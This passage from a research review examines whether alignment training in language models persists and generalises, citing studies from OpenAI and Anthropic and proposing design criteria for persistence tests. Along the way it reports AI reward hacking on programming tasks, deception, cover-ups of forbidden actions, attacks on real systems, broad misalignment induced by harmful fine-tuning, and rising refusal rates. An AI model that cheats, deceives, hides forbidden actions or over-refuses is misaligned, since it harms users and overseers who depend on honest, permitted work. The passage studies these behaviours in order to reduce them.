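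On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models still ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on good and bad examples scored about the same on all but two tests, and on one of those the model trained on bad examples did better. When the models worked as agents, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly.

The experiment tests both directions, as a test of reversion must, but its results only partly fit reversion. The two trained models converged, but in conversations their scores ended up equal to or higher than those of the model that had seen no documents. Under reversion, they would have returned to that model's level. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI misbehaviour of either kind might make the subject more prominent to a model and help it learn good conduct later.

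It is hard to say why Anthropic's documents had a lasting effect and OpenAI's did not. Anthropic's documents explained a character and its principles, while OpenAI's described choices in particular scenarios, though they also gave reasons for those choices. The models and the later training stages also differed. An experiment that put both kinds of document through both kinds of later training would separate these explanations.

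### Rewarding beneficial traits

Reinforcement learning can also teach good conduct directly. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote realistic conversations to test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, in twelve fields including health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a user wants to push new firmware to 620 warehouse robots, most of them in use, to make their lights look brighter for visitors. The grader rewards a cautious, reversible plan.

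These conversations made up 5% of one model's training data, and OpenAI's standard mix made up the other 95%. A baseline model started from the same point and was trained with the same amount of computing on the standard mix alone. On new conversations testing the traits, the first model scored 0.607 and the baseline scored 0.406.

The model also beat the baseline on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Its improvement was statistically significant on 30, and it was significantly worse on 3. The benchmarks covered deception, cheating on programming tasks, health advice and other topics, and many came from independent researchers.

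In one control, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 benchmarks unrelated to health. In another, the researchers used the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, and they found no significant improvement on the ten benchmarks they checked. The improvement therefore came from rewarding the traits and not just from exposure to the conversations.

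The model's refusal rate also rose, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But when the researchers compared only cases in which neither model refused, the trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 benchmarks, so refusals can't explain most of the gain. The near-doubling of refusals in everyday conversations is still a real drawback.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to undo the improvement in two ways. They first added prompts that told the models to play a harmful character, such as a source of bad medical advice. On five health benchmarks, this lowered the baseline's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's from 0.455 to about 0.336. Prompts that encouraged careful advice helped both models equally, so the trained model had not simply become less responsive to instructions. Because prompts do not change the weights,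 this test measures resistance to pressure during use.

The other test did change the weights. The researchers fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and measured how much their scores fell.

| Benchmark | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
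| Questions about the model's aims and values | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The fine-tuning directly opposed good medical advice, and the trait training did little to prevent that behaviour from being overwritten. It gave much more protection against side effects, meaning the spread of bad behaviour to other subjects.

However, the comparison model in this test had not been through any reinforcement learning. The natural baseline would have been a model with equal training, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that its absence leaves the cause uncertain. A long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might make a model's behaviour harder to change, whatever the training rewards.

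### Does alignment training generalise poorly?

The beneficial-trait study suggests that a little well-chosen training can improve a model's behaviour in many situations. A few months later, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic was less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. After incidents that included attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is giving more attention to the causes of misbehaviour.

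The two accounts are compatible, because "often" allows for exceptions and the beneficial-trait study describes one successful recipe. Kutasov and colleagues observed both outcomes in their experiments, where the effects of training on test-like scenarios stayed narrow but the effects of training on advice spread.

A large average gain can still leave many failures. Training on health conversations raised a model's score for avoiding cheating from 0.136 to 0.400 out of 1 on impossible programming tasks, which it can pass only by cheating. That is impressive transfer, but a researcher who investigates incidents would still find plenty of cheating.

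The evidence on why the effects of training spread is more mixed. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that a few broad traits partly govern many kinds of good behaviour, so reinforcing those traits should help everywhere. Their measurements moderately support this. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only 0.107. A single common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. Good behaviour on one test is therefore some evidence of good behaviour on another, but most of the variation is specific to particular tests, as one would expect if training often has narrow effects.

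Success may also depend on how hard developers search for a training method that generalises. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to audits with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods were selected through a search guided by safety benchmarks, so they show what is possible for problems developers can already measure. They provide little evidence about how well a typical attempt generalises, or about failures nobody has thought to test.

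Lindsey's assessment concerns how far training carries over to new situations, and leaves open whether its effects survive further training.

### What a sound test of persistence needs

A test of whether a trained behaviour persists needs situations unlike those used in training, because otherwise researchers cannot tell a lasting trait from a memorised response. It also needs a later training stage that doesn't score the behaviour, or it measures only generalisation. Finally, it needs a control model with the same amount of training.

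The control matters because later training may change the behaviour in any model. Suppose researchers train one model to admit uncertainty, give a control model an equal amount of ordinary training, and then give both the same training on programming.

| | Admits uncertainty before the programming stage | Admits uncertainty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 80% | 60% |
| Control | 30% | 45% |
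| Difference | 50 points | 15 points |

The programming stage made the control admit uncertainty more often, so only 15 of the 50 points gained from the original training remain. If we looked only at the trained model, we would conclude that three-quarters of the behaviour had survived. This worry is realistic because, in OpenAI's experiment with documents, scores on almost all the conversational tests rose during reinforcement learning that included no safety training.

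The existing experiments meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Experiment | New situations | Later stage that does not score the behaviour | Control with equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues: constitutional documents, then reinforcement learning | Yes | No, it rewarded harmlessness | No, the baseline skipped the documents |
| OpenAI: fictional scenarios, then reasoning training | Yes | Yes | Yes, when comparing good and bad examples |
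| Jagadeesh and colleagues: trait training, then harmful fine-tuning | Yes | Only for behaviour unrelated to health | No, the baseline had no reinforcement learning |

The experiment that comes closest to meeting all three found the least persistence, but it tested only one model and one kind of document. The most useful next step would be to repeat the harmful fine-tuning on the beneficial-trait study's matched baseline, then train both models at length on ordinary programming tasks.

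Researchers should also check that the later stage taught the models something. A stage with a tiny learning rate will preserve nearly any behaviour because it barely changes the model, so researchers should compare models that have learned the new task equally well, as Shenfeld and colleagues did. Testing both a neutral later stage and one that conflicts with the behaviour would help to separate drift from overwriting. If the behaviour disappears, briefly repeating the original training can show how much was lost. A behaviour that first took 500 updates to learn but returns after ten was probably still present in some form.
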